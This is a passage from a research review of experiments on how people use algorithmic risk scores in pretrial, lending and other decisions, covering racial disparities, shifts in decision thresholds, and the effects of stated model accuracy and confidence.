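Four of the five influence results use the same Baseline group to estimate what people would have predicted without a score, so a chance error in that group's averages would affect all four. The condition in which people predicted first avoids this problem because it uses each participant's own first answer. Its gap of 0.07 was small but highly significant. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* also found a difference in this direction. The disparity seems to be real, but its size is uncertain.

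Few participants described race as part of their strategy. At the end of the second experiment, 4.4% of those assessing defendants said they had considered race and 2.2% said they had deliberately ignored it.

### Whether the deviations were mistakes

Raising Black defendants' scores would improve predictions only if Black defendants were more likely to violate the terms of release than white defendants with the same score. Black defendants did commit violations more often overall, but the scores already reflect much of this difference because Black defendants had longer criminal records on average.

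Green and Chen checked the model's calibration and found no significant difference of this kind, but their check could easily miss a real difference of two or three points at any one score, which is about the size of participants' adjustments. If 1,500 Black and 1,000 white defendants had a score of 30%, for example, their violation rates would typically differ by about two points by chance alone.

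The outcomes of the defendants whom participants assessed don't settle the question either:

| Share who committed a violation | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All released defendants | 33.1% | 25.6% | 7.5 points |
| First experiment | 31.4% | 27.4% | 4.0 points |
| Second experiment | 39.9% | 21.3% | 18.6 points |

In the first experiment, the two groups' violation rates were closer together than in the full data, although their criminal records differed more. The scores therefore probably overstated the difference between the groups, and participants widened it further. In the second experiment, the difference in violation rates was much larger. The scores would have reflected part of it, but with only 178 Black and 122 white defendants, chance could easily have raised or lowered the difference by five points. Participants widened the predicted gap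 by 2.3 points, which may have improved their predictions by chance. The full data are a better guide, and they suggest that widening the gap doesn't generally improve predictions.

When a sound risk score is higher than a person's own estimate, the best response is to adopt the score. In the influence results, participants moved less of the way towards higher scores for white defendants than for Black defendants, so their final estimates for white defendants were further from the best answer. If the scores were sound, this disparity is undue leniency towards white defendants.

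In either case, the disparity has little effect on overall accuracy and matters mainly because people treat the two groups differently. Raising sound scores by 2.4 points lowers the average Brier score by 0.024², or about 0.0006. By comparison, participants' predictions in the first experiment scored 0.021 below the model's.

A model can also be well calibrated by race over one period and not over another. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested whether scores from a different model, COMPAS, fully account for racial differences in reoffending. It found no racial difference within risk groups over short periods, but a difference became detectable in the low-risk group after about nine months. Any test of whether race adds information to a score therefore has to specify the period.

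### Whether scores widen the gap overall

Neither measure shows whether people treat Black and white defendants more differently with scores than without them. The deviation measure compares the model with people who see its scores, and people who don't see them might deviate from the model even more. The influence measure is calculated separately for higher and lower scores, so it doesn't give the overall effect.

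Some of Green and Chen's other results suggest that the scores improved predictions about equally for both groups. Seeing the scores closed 58.7% of the gap in Brier score between unaided participants and the model for Black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. The participants who saw the scores still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Scores may also widen the racial gap in detention by changing how people turn perceived risk into a decision.

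Algorithmic advice can also narrow racial gaps. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Without the algorithm, Black children with below-median predicted risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar risk. Access to the algorithm reduced this gap. The estimate is imprecise because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but also few high-quality studies.

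### When only race or ethnicity differs

Green and Chen used real defendants, so the Black and white defendants also differed in their criminal records. Mallari and colleagues isolated the effect of race by showing the same profile with different races. They recruited 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers and showed them no algorithmic predictions. Each worker judged three versions of 20 profiles, all mixed together. One version had a race label and photo identifying the person as Black, one had a label and photo identifying the person as white, and one had neither.

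Participants predicted reoffending for 54.0% of the profiles when the defendant appeared as Black and 55.0% when the same defendant appeared as white, a small but statistically significant difference in favour of Black defendants. The difference was 1.3 points among women and 0.5 points among men, and only the women's result was significant. Mallari and colleagues conclude that race affected women but not men, but they tested the two groups separately, which doesn't establish that the effect differed between them.

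In an earlier experiment with another 1,600 workers, Mallari and colleagues found that adding only a race label or only a photo did not significantly change predictions. Adding both reduced predictions of reoffending from 54.7% to 53.1%, and the reduction appeared only for Black defendants. They suggest that photos may make people see defendants as more human. Participants may also have become more careful to avoid appearing biased once race was obvious.

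These results count against Green and Chen's concern that disparities might be greater in a courtroom because a judge sees the defendant's face. They also fit the view that criminal records explain much of the difference in deviations. But the experiment didn't include a risk score, so it can't show whether race changes how people respond to one.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this kind of response in another setting. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. It resembles the greater influence of higher risk scores for Black defendants, but a difference in criminal records can't explain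 it here. They found no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert, so the problem may apply to advice in general.

### Whether people notice a biased model

Human oversight could still protect defendants if people noticed when a model treated one group worse. In the first experiment, Green and Chen asked participants to rate the model's fairness. These ratings were not significantly related to the difference between the model's false positive rates for Black and white defendants in each participant's 25 cases.

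This result provides little evidence about whether people can recognise bias. Participants never learned the outcomes, so they couldn't know which high scores were false positives. Each participant would also have seen only about two false positives on average, so chance largely determined how unfair the model appeared by this measure.

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) describes a loan experiment at the University of Toronto in which some of the predictions were deliberately biased. The 179 participants saw predictions and outcomes for five men and five women. Four of the men and four of the women had repaid their loans. Some participants believed that a statistical model had made the predictions, and others believed that a credit analyst had.

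In every version, four of the ten predictions were wrong, each giving a low chance of repayment to someone who repaid. These errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, but all four women who had repaid and none of the men in the biased version. After each prediction, participants saw whether the applicant had repaid and rated the prediction's fairness.

Participants' ratings dropped after the first error. The ratings dropped significantly more for the model than for the analyst when the predictions were biased, but the difference was not significant when the predictions were unbiased. Mok and colleagues conclude that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans for the same biased mistakes.

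It is less clear that participants had recognised the bias by then. The four errors were randomly ordered among ten cases, so a participant would have seen only about one correct prediction, on average, before the first error, and one wrongly rejected woman is very weak evidence of a pattern.

Written comments at the end show that some participants noticed the bias. One pointed out that the model had never predicted that a woman would repay. Coders found complaints about unfairness in 8 of 34 informative comments about the model and 4 of 44 about the analyst. But the comments did not reliably reflect actual bias. One participant called the model "most strongly biased regarding gender" after seeing the unbiased version, and two who saw the biased analyst described the analyst as fair. The bias was also extreme, since the biased version rejected every woman who would have repaid. A small difference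 in false positive rates, like the one in Green and Chen's pretrial model, would be much harder to notice.

In the more recent *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) told people about possible bias instead of expecting them to find it. They asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions without help, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They assigned the same criminal histories equally to Black and white defendants and to men and women, so differences in criminal records could not explain differences in treatment.

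Participants who saw the display showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations and used random numbers to generate the bias levels in the display, so the experiment tested how people responded to a warning, not whether they could recognise a biased model. Decisions with the display were only marginally fairer than with the balanced recommendations alone, which suggests the recommendations produced much of the improvement.

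## Do risk scores change decisions as well as predictions?

A judge who thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of violating the terms of release still has to decide whether that risk is too high to release him. Court records can show whether such estimates are accurate. The decision also depends on values, such as how much weight to give the defendant's liberty or the harm that weeks in jail would do to his job and family. Courts adopt risk scores to improve predictions, but a score could also change how much risk people are willing to accept.

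In practice, decisions can differ widely from predictions. Fogliato and colleagues found that among people facing drug charges in Pennsylvania, judges incarcerated 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost the same rearrest rates (47% and 45%). The judges must have been responding to something other than the risk of rearrest, most likely the seriousness of the offence.

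Economists describe the willingness to accept risk as a threshold. According to McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, a judge who wants to minimise the expected harm from mistakes should detain a defendant only if the risk is above

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

where *d* is the harm of detaining someone who would have complied and *r* is the harm of releasing someone who goes on to violate the terms. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongful detention is three times as bad, it is 75%. Real people don't switch sharply from release to detention at one number, so experimenters estimate a decision rule, which is how likely people are to detain or reject someone at each level of perceived risk.

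### An experiment that separates the two

Earlier sentencing experiments, including one with judges, compared decisions made with and without a score. If the decisions differed, researchers couldn't tell whether the score changed people's decision rule or only their estimate of the risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate these effects. Green and Chen ran it on Mechanical Turk in May 2020 and analysed the answers of 2,140 people.

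Of these, 1,040 assessed defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 assessed applicants for government home-improvement loans. In the loan setting, participants had to balance the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes who can't get affordable loans from banks. Green and Chen know of no government that uses risk scores for such loans. They took the loan cases from Lending Club's records. The models were like those in their earlier experiments, with an AUC of 0.67 for defendants and 0.69 for loans. Participants saw the scores without any recommendation.

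In each setting, half the participants saw the model's risk scores and half did not. Within each half, about three quarters made decisions on 30 cases, choosing whether to release or detain each defendant, or whether to approve or reject each loan. The rest predicted the risk in 40 cases. Everyone's cases came from the same 300 defendants or 300 loan applicants.

Green and Chen asked one group for risk estimates and another for decisions, because a question about risk makes people think about risk even if they never see a score, which could hide the effect they were looking for. They inferred the deciders' perceived risk from the predictors' answers. If the predictors who saw no score gave a defendant an average risk of 42%, for example, Green and Chen assigned a perceived risk of 42% to every decision about that defendant by people who saw no score. They did the same for people who saw a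 score. Each average came from about 18 predictions and had a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

They then used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate the odds of detention or rejection to the perceived risk, whether participants saw the score, and the interaction between the two. The model also allowed for harsher and more lenient participants, differences between cases, and changes as participants worked through their 30 cases. If scores affect only predictions, people should make the same decisions at a given perceived risk whether or not they see a score. If scores make people warier, people who see them will detain or reject more often at every level of perceived risk. If scores make people more sensitive to risk, the curve relating perceived risk to detention or rejection will be steeper.

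The next table gives the basic results. A decision counts as accurate if the participant released someone who then complied, approved someone who then repaid, or turned down someone who did not comply or repay.

| | Loans, no score | Loans, with score | Pretrial, no score | Pretrial, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 38.5% | 24.3% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Average Brier score of predictions (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
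| Rejected or detained | 22.1% | 23.1% | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Accuracy of decisions | 72.2% | 70.5% | 56.7% | 58.4% |

Predictions improved in both settings. Decisions became slightly more accurate in the pretrial setting and slightly less accurate for loans. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks because judging these decisions as predictions of risk is a simplification when risk was only one of several factors. The measure also counts both kinds of mistake equally. Since 15.3% of the loan applicants defaulted, a participant who approved everyone would have been 84.7% accurate.

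### Loans: lower perceived risk, but no more approvals

Without scores, people greatly overestimated the risk of default. The scores corrected much of this, lowering the perceived risk for 92% of applicants. Even so, participants did not approve more loans. The rejection rate stayed at about 22% to 23%, and its small increase was not statistically significant.

In the regression, participants who saw risk scores were more likely to reject an applicant than participants who perceived the same risk but saw no scores. The table shows the fitted decision rules for both settings.

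| Perceived risk | Rejects loan, no score | Rejects loan, with score | Detains, no score | Detains, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
| 50% | 23.9% | 45.8% | 56.4% | 61.1% |
| 70% | 50.8% | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.8% |

An applicant with the average perceived risk shows how the two effects cancelled out. The fitted curve gives a 14% chance of rejection at a perceived risk of 38.5% without the score. At 24.3% with the score, the chance is again 14%. If the score had lowered only the perceived risk and left the decision rule alone, it would have been 6%. (These figures are below the overall rejection rate because they describe a typical participant, and a minority rejected far more applicants.)

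The typical participant became more likely to reject than approve an applicant at a perceived risk of about 69% without the score and about 53% with it. By McLaughlin and Spiess's formula, someone with a threshold of 69% treats refusing a reliable borrower as 2.2 times as bad as lending to a defaulter, while someone with a threshold of 53% treats the two mistakes as almost equally bad. Both thresholds are extrapolations, because few applicants had a perceived risk near these levels.

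### Pretrial: a steeper decision rule

Participants who saw risk scores were less likely to detain defendants with a perceived risk below about 42% and more likely to detain those above it. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 when participants saw the score, compared with 1.82 when they didn't.

"More risk-averse" therefore describes the loan result well but not the pretrial result. Overall detention fell by 2.4 percentage points, and what Green and Chen call the false positive rate fell from 26.9% to 24.4%. The perceived risk at which detention became more likely than release barely changed, from 46% to 45%. Participants' decisions depended more strongly on risk, but they did not tolerate less of it overall.

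A steeper decision rule can widen racial gaps even if it doesn't use race. Black defendants had longer criminal records on average, so more of them were above the level at which scores increased detention. Detention fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants, so the gap grew from 9.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Green and Chen also report that the overall gap grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points, but they don't explain why the figures differ.

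Participants didn't seem to notice any change in how they decided. After making their decisions, those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Both groups gave similar answers when asked to divide 100 points among the goals a decision-maker should pursue. In the loan setting, people without scores gave 41 points to the applicant's likelihood of repaying, and people with scores gave it 39.

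### Where the headline figures come from

Green and Chen report that the change in decision rule "reduced government aid by 8.3%" and raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Both figures are differences in percentage points. They come from simulations because no participant in the experiment combined the better predictions of people who saw a risk score with the decision rule of people who did not.

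To simulate such people, Green and Chen fitted one set of equations that estimated the perceived risk of a case from the facts in its profile, with and without the score. A second set estimated the chance of detention or rejection from the perceived risk and the same facts, again with and without the score. They applied both sets to 4,375 defendants and 4,231 loan applicants who had not appeared in the experiment. By combining predictions made with a score and decisions made without one, they estimated what would happen if scores improved predictions and did nothing else. They then drew random decisions from the estimated chances 1,000 times.

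| | Score changes only predictions | Score also changes the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loans rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Accuracy of loan decisions | 75.6% | 70.7% |
| Gap between Black and white detention rates | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |
| Accuracy of pretrial decisions | 57.7% | 60.4% |

The 8.3 points are the difference between rejection rates of 14.9% and 23.2%, and represent loans that better predictions could have led to but did not. The simulated rejection rate was 22.2% without any score, so introducing the score reduced lending by only one point.

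The change in the pretrial decision rule lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 points. Whether this is harmful depends on whether one compares each group with its own earlier detention rate or with the other group. Fewer defendants of both races were detained and more decisions were accurate, but white defendants benefited more.

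The simulations make these estimates look more certain than they are. Green and Chen report *p*-values below 0.001, but all 1,000 trials used the same fitted equations, so the *p*-values reflect only random variation between trials and not uncertainty in the equations. Even without that uncertainty, the 1.9-point increase in the racial gap was only about as large as the typical variation between trials. The loan result is much larger, so it would be harder to explain by chance.

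### If scores make people agree more

The steeper pretrial curve could have arisen without anyone changing how they weigh risk. Suppose every participant detains defendants whose risk they put above 45%. Without scores, participants disagree about a defendant whose average perceived risk is 30%, and those who put his risk at 50% or 60% will detain him. If seeing the same score brings their estimates closer together, fewer estimates will be above 45% and detention will fall. For a defendant whose average perceived risk is 60%, fewer estimates will be below 45%, so detention will rise. The curve becomes steeper around the threshold, as in the pretrial data, even though the threshold hasn't moved.

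By a rough calculation, greater agreement among participants could account for all of the steepening if their predictions about the same defendant had a standard deviation of about 27 points without scores and 16 with them. The calculation uses the slopes of the logistic curves, which correspond to a spread in people's estimates and thresholds with a standard deviation of about 30 points without scores and 21 with them. It also uses the average standard deviation of predictions about the same defendant, which was 22 points across the two conditions. A drop from 27 to 16 points is large, but participants in Green and Chen's first experiment copied the score in 41% of their predictions, so some increase in agreement is very likely.

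Green and Chen don't discuss this possibility directly, but they respond to a similar one, that scores make people more confident in their estimates. They argue that greater confidence should reduce rejections of low-risk applicants and increase rejections of high-risk ones, but loan rejections rose at every level of risk. Someone who becomes more certain that an applicant will repay has no reason to become twice as likely to reject them. Scores also had no significant effect on participants' reported confidence. The first argument also counts against greater agreement as an explanation, but only for loans. For defendants, Green and Chen reply that greater confidence would have the same effect as caring more about risk, since both would give risk more influence over who is detained. They are right about the outcome, but this reply weakens the claim that scores changed people's priorities.

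### If people decide by rank

Another explanation fits both settings. Participants who make decisions don't have to state a percentage, and may turn down the cases that look worst compared with the others they have seen. Suppose a participant rejects the riskiest-looking fifth of applicants, with or without scores. Participants asked for predictions might estimate those applicants' risk at above 50% without scores, but above 35% with them. The participant making decisions would then appear more risk-averse with scores, despite rejecting the same people, because the predictors' estimates have fallen.

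The loan results are similar. People predicting without scores gave an average risk of 38.5% for applicants of whom 15.3% defaulted, which suggests that many had little idea what a normal default rate is. Predictors who saw the scores learned what rate was normal. People who made loan decisions by comparing applicants with one another didn't need to know this, and their rejection rate hardly changed when they saw the scores.

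Deciding by rank would also steepen the pretrial curve. A previous failure to appear in court had by far the largest effect on perceived risk, adding 28 points without the score and 20 with it. If participants had kept detaining the same defendants, the same difference in detention would have corresponded to a smaller difference in perceived risk. This alone would make the curve about 36% steeper, compared with the 45% that Green and Chen observed. The calculation ignores the other facts in the profile, and participants did change some decisions, since detention fell. But it suggests that much of the steepening could come from the change in perceived risk.

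Green and Chen come closest to this explanation when they answer the objection that scores might influence predictors more than deciders. They accept that scores could influence deciders less, but argue that this isn't enough to explain the loan results. Although scores reduced the perceived risk of 92% of applicants, nearly half of those applicants became more likely to be rejected. Green and Chen say this could happen only if scores pushed predictors' and deciders' estimates in opposite directions.

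That reply is not convincing, because chance could produce the same pattern. Each applicant received only about 40 decisions in each condition, so the difference between the two rejection rates would typically vary by about 9 points through sampling alone. Even if the scores had no effect on decisions, about half of the applicants would have a higher rejection rate in the group with scores.

The deciders did use the scores, however. Applicants whose perceived risk fell more than average also did better in the decisions, a statistically significant relationship. Green and Chen describe it as weak, with a 10-point difference in the change in perceived risk corresponding to a difference of about 4 points in the change in rejection. Measurement noise probably makes the link look weaker than it is, because the change in each applicant's perceived risk has a standard error of about 7 points. So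 deciders seem to have used the scores to distinguish between applicants without concluding that applicants in general were safer. They may have decided by rank, or they may have seen that the risk was lower and become more cautious.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling the control group only the average default rate. If participants judge each applicant against a fixed threshold, they should approve more loans once they learn that only about 15% of applicants default. If they decide by rank, their decisions should stay the same.

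In the loan setting, much better predictions led to no additional lending, but the remedy might depend on why. People who decide by rank may need guidance on what level of risk is acceptable, while people whom the scores have made more cautious may need reminders of what the loans are for.

Detention changed in a consistent direction, so Green and Chen also reject the possibility that scores merely add random noise to decisions. They concede that scores might make loans seem less beneficial instead of making default seem worse, but think this effect is unlikely to be large enough to explain the results. Even if it were, they say, the scores would still change decisions in a way that nobody intended.

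### Later evidence on decision rules

Green and Chen have replicated their own pretrial results. They ran a pilot with 240 participants in December 2019 and repeated it with 250 in May 2020, mainly to check whether the pandemic had affected people's behaviour. The detention rates for the 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two pilots, and the decision rules did not differ significantly. The pilots did not include loans, so they add no support for the increase in risk aversion.

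The closest independent test seems to be an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which appeared in the same month as Green and Chen's. Participants often predicted rearrest even when they put its likelihood below 50%, and they mostly followed no fixed threshold. But the relationship between their risk estimates and their yes-or-no answers was very similar with and without the model's score, so the score did not noticeably change how people in this experiment turned estimates into answers.

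This is some evidence against Green and Chen's conclusion, but it doesn't refute it. Participants predicted whether someone would be rearrested, not whether to jail them, so they had no competing goals to balance. They also had to estimate the risk every time. Green and Chen didn't ask people making decisions for this estimate because they feared that asking would hide the effect.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a decision rule might change because people treat the algorithm's advice as a default and feel worse about mistakes made against that advice. For example, a judge might fear public criticism for releasing someone with a high score who then commits a crime. Suppose that wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad, but either feels 50% worse if it contradicts the advice. The judge then detains defendants whose risk is above 60% (1.5/2.5) when the algorithm favours release,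 and above 40% (1/2.5) when it favours detention. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 50% goes free in the first case and to jail in the second.

The theory can apply to scores without an explicit recommendation, because people may read a high score as advice to detain. It predicts less detention of low-scoring defendants and more detention of high-scoring ones, much as in the pretrial setting. It fits the loan results less well, because most of the loan scores were low, and participants who read them as advice to approve should have become more willing to lend. It can explain those results only if participants saw even a modest risk of default as a warning. Online workers also had no reason to fear criticism, although they may still have disliked being wrong after ignoring advice.

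Other research on human use of AI often assumes that the decision threshold does not change. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists for both a probability of disease and a decision on whether to treat or follow up, with and without AI predictions. In their model, the AI can change a radiologist's beliefs, but each radiologist gives false alarms the same weight relative to missed diseases with and without AI. Such data could show whether AI advice changes that relative weight, because the same person gives both the probability and the decision.

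## Does stating the model's accuracy or confidence help?

People who use a model can learn about its reliability in several ways. They may be told its overall accuracy, as when Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants that their program was right about 68% of defendants. They may see a confidence level for each prediction, such as a 90% chance that the model is right about this defendant. Or they may read a general warning about the model's limits, like the one Wisconsin requires. Only the confidence level varies from case to case, so only it can show people which predictions to doubt. It improves their decisions only if it is well calibrated and they have a better alternative to the predictions they doubt.

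### Two equally accurate models

Suppose models A and B are each right in 70 of 100 cases, and a person working alone is right in 60. Model A gives a confidence of 70% in every case. Model B gives 90% in 50 cases, of which it gets 45 right, and 50% in the other 50, of which it gets 25 right. Both are well calibrated, and anyone who always follows either model gets 70 cases right.

With model B, the person can do better by following only the confident advice. That gives 45 correct answers in the first half and 30 in the second, or 75 in total. Model A gives no reason to prefer one half of the cases to the other, and following it in a random half gives only 35 + 30 = 65.

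Now add a model C, which gives the same confidence figures as B but is right 70% of the time in both halves:

| Model | Confidence | Correct if the person always follows | Correct if the person follows half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% in every case | 70 | 65 (a random half) |
| B | 90% or 50%, well calibrated | 70 | 75 (the confident half) |
| C | 90% or 50%, but always right 70% of the time | 70 | 65 (the confident half) |

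C's confidence makes decisions worse, because it leads people to reject advice that was better than their own judgment. Even B's confidence helps only if the person does better than the model in the 50 cases where the model is less confident. If the person is right in 25 of those cases, the total is 70 again.

A risk score already indicates the model's confidence. A score of 10% is equivalent to predicting no violation with 90% confidence, while a score of 50% favours neither outcome. Green and Chen's participants therefore had a well-calibrated confidence level for every defendant, but they still made the model's predictions worse. People also can't use a confidence level to spot a typing mistake in a defendant's record, because the model calculates it from that record.

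### Telling people how often the model is right

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers responded to a model's stated overall accuracy. Participants read 40 profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each answer, they saw the model's prediction and could change their own. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some participants were told that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, while others were told nothing about its accuracy.

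In the first 20 cases, participants who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than other participants did. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Participants then learned that the model had been right in 80% of those cases. In the remaining 20 cases, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation.

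A second experiment, with 757 people, used models that were right in either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. After learning that the model had been right in only 55% of them, people who had been told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it significantly more than people who had been told 60%. They had good reason to discard the 90% figure, because a model that accurate would do this badly on 20 cases less than once in 10,000 attempts. When the model had been right in all 20 cases, people who had been told 60% still followed it less than people who had been told 90%, although a 60% accurate model would almost never get 20 cases in a row right.

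A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50% and 90%. This time the stated figure still had an effect after the model had performed poorly in the first half. The accuracy participants saw in the first half also affected how often they followed the model in the second, whichever figure they had been given.

Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, but not whether they followed it in the right cases. Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), provides some evidence on that. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, point out that information about the model's accuracy made participants in that experiment accept more of its advice, whether or not the advice was correct. This still improved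 their answers, because the model was far more accurate than unaided participants, who did barely better than a coin toss.

A correct accuracy figure can therefore be useful without helping anyone detect errors, because it encourages people to follow a model that is more accurate than they are. But an inflated figure would make them follow a poor model too. Yin's participants followed identical predictions more often because they had been given a higher accuracy figure.

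*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, a newer experiment in *Decision Analysis*, extends the result to other sources of advice by comparing algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. Telling participants how accurate each source was increased their use of advice from all three, and they used the more accurate sources more. The experiment again measured how much advice people used, not whether they could recognise bad advice.

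People don't always follow a model, even when they have clear information about its accuracy. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues asked people to guess from three grades whether a student was on the honours roll. The researchers gave participants a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, and warned some of them that most people cannot beat the rule and that those who try do much worse. Most participants departed from it anyway and scored lower than they would have by following it.

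*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar shortfall with a modern system. Participants were told that the AI had answered about 76% of earlier questions correctly. Seeing its answers improved their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8%. If the AI was anywhere near as accurate on their questions, they would have done far better by copying its answers.

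### Comparing the model with oneself

Stating an algorithm's overall accuracy can help people use its advice selectively if they know which cases they can handle themselves. Liang and colleagues tested this in three experiments with Australian psychology students. In most of the experiments, participants watched a cloud of moving dots and judged whether some of the dots were drifting left or right. People were right about 95% of the time on easy displays, where many dots moved together, and only slightly more than half the time on hard ones, where very few did. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and participants knew this. The best strategy was to ignore it on easy displays and follow it on hard ones.

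Participants moved in that direction but not far enough. When the advice appeared automatically, 32 students were right 92% of the time on easy displays, so they must have overruled most of the wrong advice. On hard displays they were right 60% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if they had copied the advice. Another 55 students, who looked for signs of cancer in mammograms, had almost the same results.

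In the next experiment, 162 students could request the advice by pressing a key and waiting one second. They requested it for 8% of the easy displays. For the hard displays, students who had practised only on easy ones requested it 30% of the time, compared with 40% for those who had also practised on hard ones and learned how badly they did. Practising on the hard displays did not make students better at seeing the motion, so its main benefit was to show them that they needed help.

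Liang and colleagues explained the best strategy to about half of 65 students. These students requested advice on 56% of the hard displays and were right 65% of the time, compared with 47% and 63% for the other students. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some students may have wanted to practise the hard displays, or to test the algorithm before relying on it.

These participants distinguished right advice from wrong only on the easy displays, where they could see the answer. When they requested advice on a hard display, every group accepted it at least 83% of the time on average, even when it was wrong. Their success depended on knowing their own ability. In risk prediction, laypeople can rarely be nearly certain of the answer, and Green and Chen found that people's confidence was a poor guide to how well they predicted.

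People rely on their own confidence when deciding whether to switch to an AI's answer, even when that confidence may be unwarranted. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in a participant's first answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This reluctance preserves wrong answers as readily as right ones unless the confident answers are more often right.

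### Confidence in individual predictions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's confidence helps people decide when to follow its predictions. They asked 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and education, and showed what share of people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000. Participants practised on 20 cases with feedback and then judged 40 more, earning 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one.

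Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues checked that these figures were well calibrated. They chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that participants would see plenty of low-confidence predictions. On these cases, the model was right 75% of the time, and participants working alone were right 65% of the time.

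Participants who did not see the model's confidence followed its predictions about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it followed the predictions much more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to follow them slightly less often when it was below 60%. These adjustments were in the right direction, since the model's confident predictions were more often correct. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of participants who saw no confidence.

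Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between people's mistakes and the model's. When the model was confident, participants usually agreed with it already, so relying on it more changed few answers. When it was unsure, participants found the case hard too, so knowing that the model might be wrong did not give them a better answer. On average, they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. If a prediction has a 55% chance of being right, someone who overrides it without further information will be right only 45% of the time.

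Zhang and colleagues also trained a second version of the model without marital status and told some participants that they had this fact and the model didn't. This made no significant difference either. Marital status was the most useful of the eight facts, but leaving it out reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. With 36 people in each half of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues could also have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

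A larger experiment seems to contradict the finding that confidence changes how often people follow a model. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 Mechanical Turk workers the speed-dating task and randomly varied three things. The model's confidence was always between 50% and 80% for some participants and always between 80% and 100% for others. Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its actual accuracy in the first 20 cases was 55% or 95%. Participants then learned the model's actual accuracy on those cases and judged 20 more, with every group seeing the same predictions.

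High confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right. Among participants whose model was right 55% of the time, it raised their average estimate of that likelihood by about 7 percentage points in the first half. But high confidence had no reliable effect on how often they switched to the model's answer. Raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% changed their estimate by less than 3 points but increased switching by 5.5 points.

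In the second half, the accuracy participants had just seen had the largest effect on switching. Raising it from 55% to 95% increased the switching rate by 0.75 standard deviations. Higher stated accuracy increased the rate by 0.19 standard deviations, and confidence had no clear effect. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suspect that confidence's effect on people's beliefs was partly anchoring, because participants saw the confidence as a number between 0 and 1 and then gave their own belief on the same scale.

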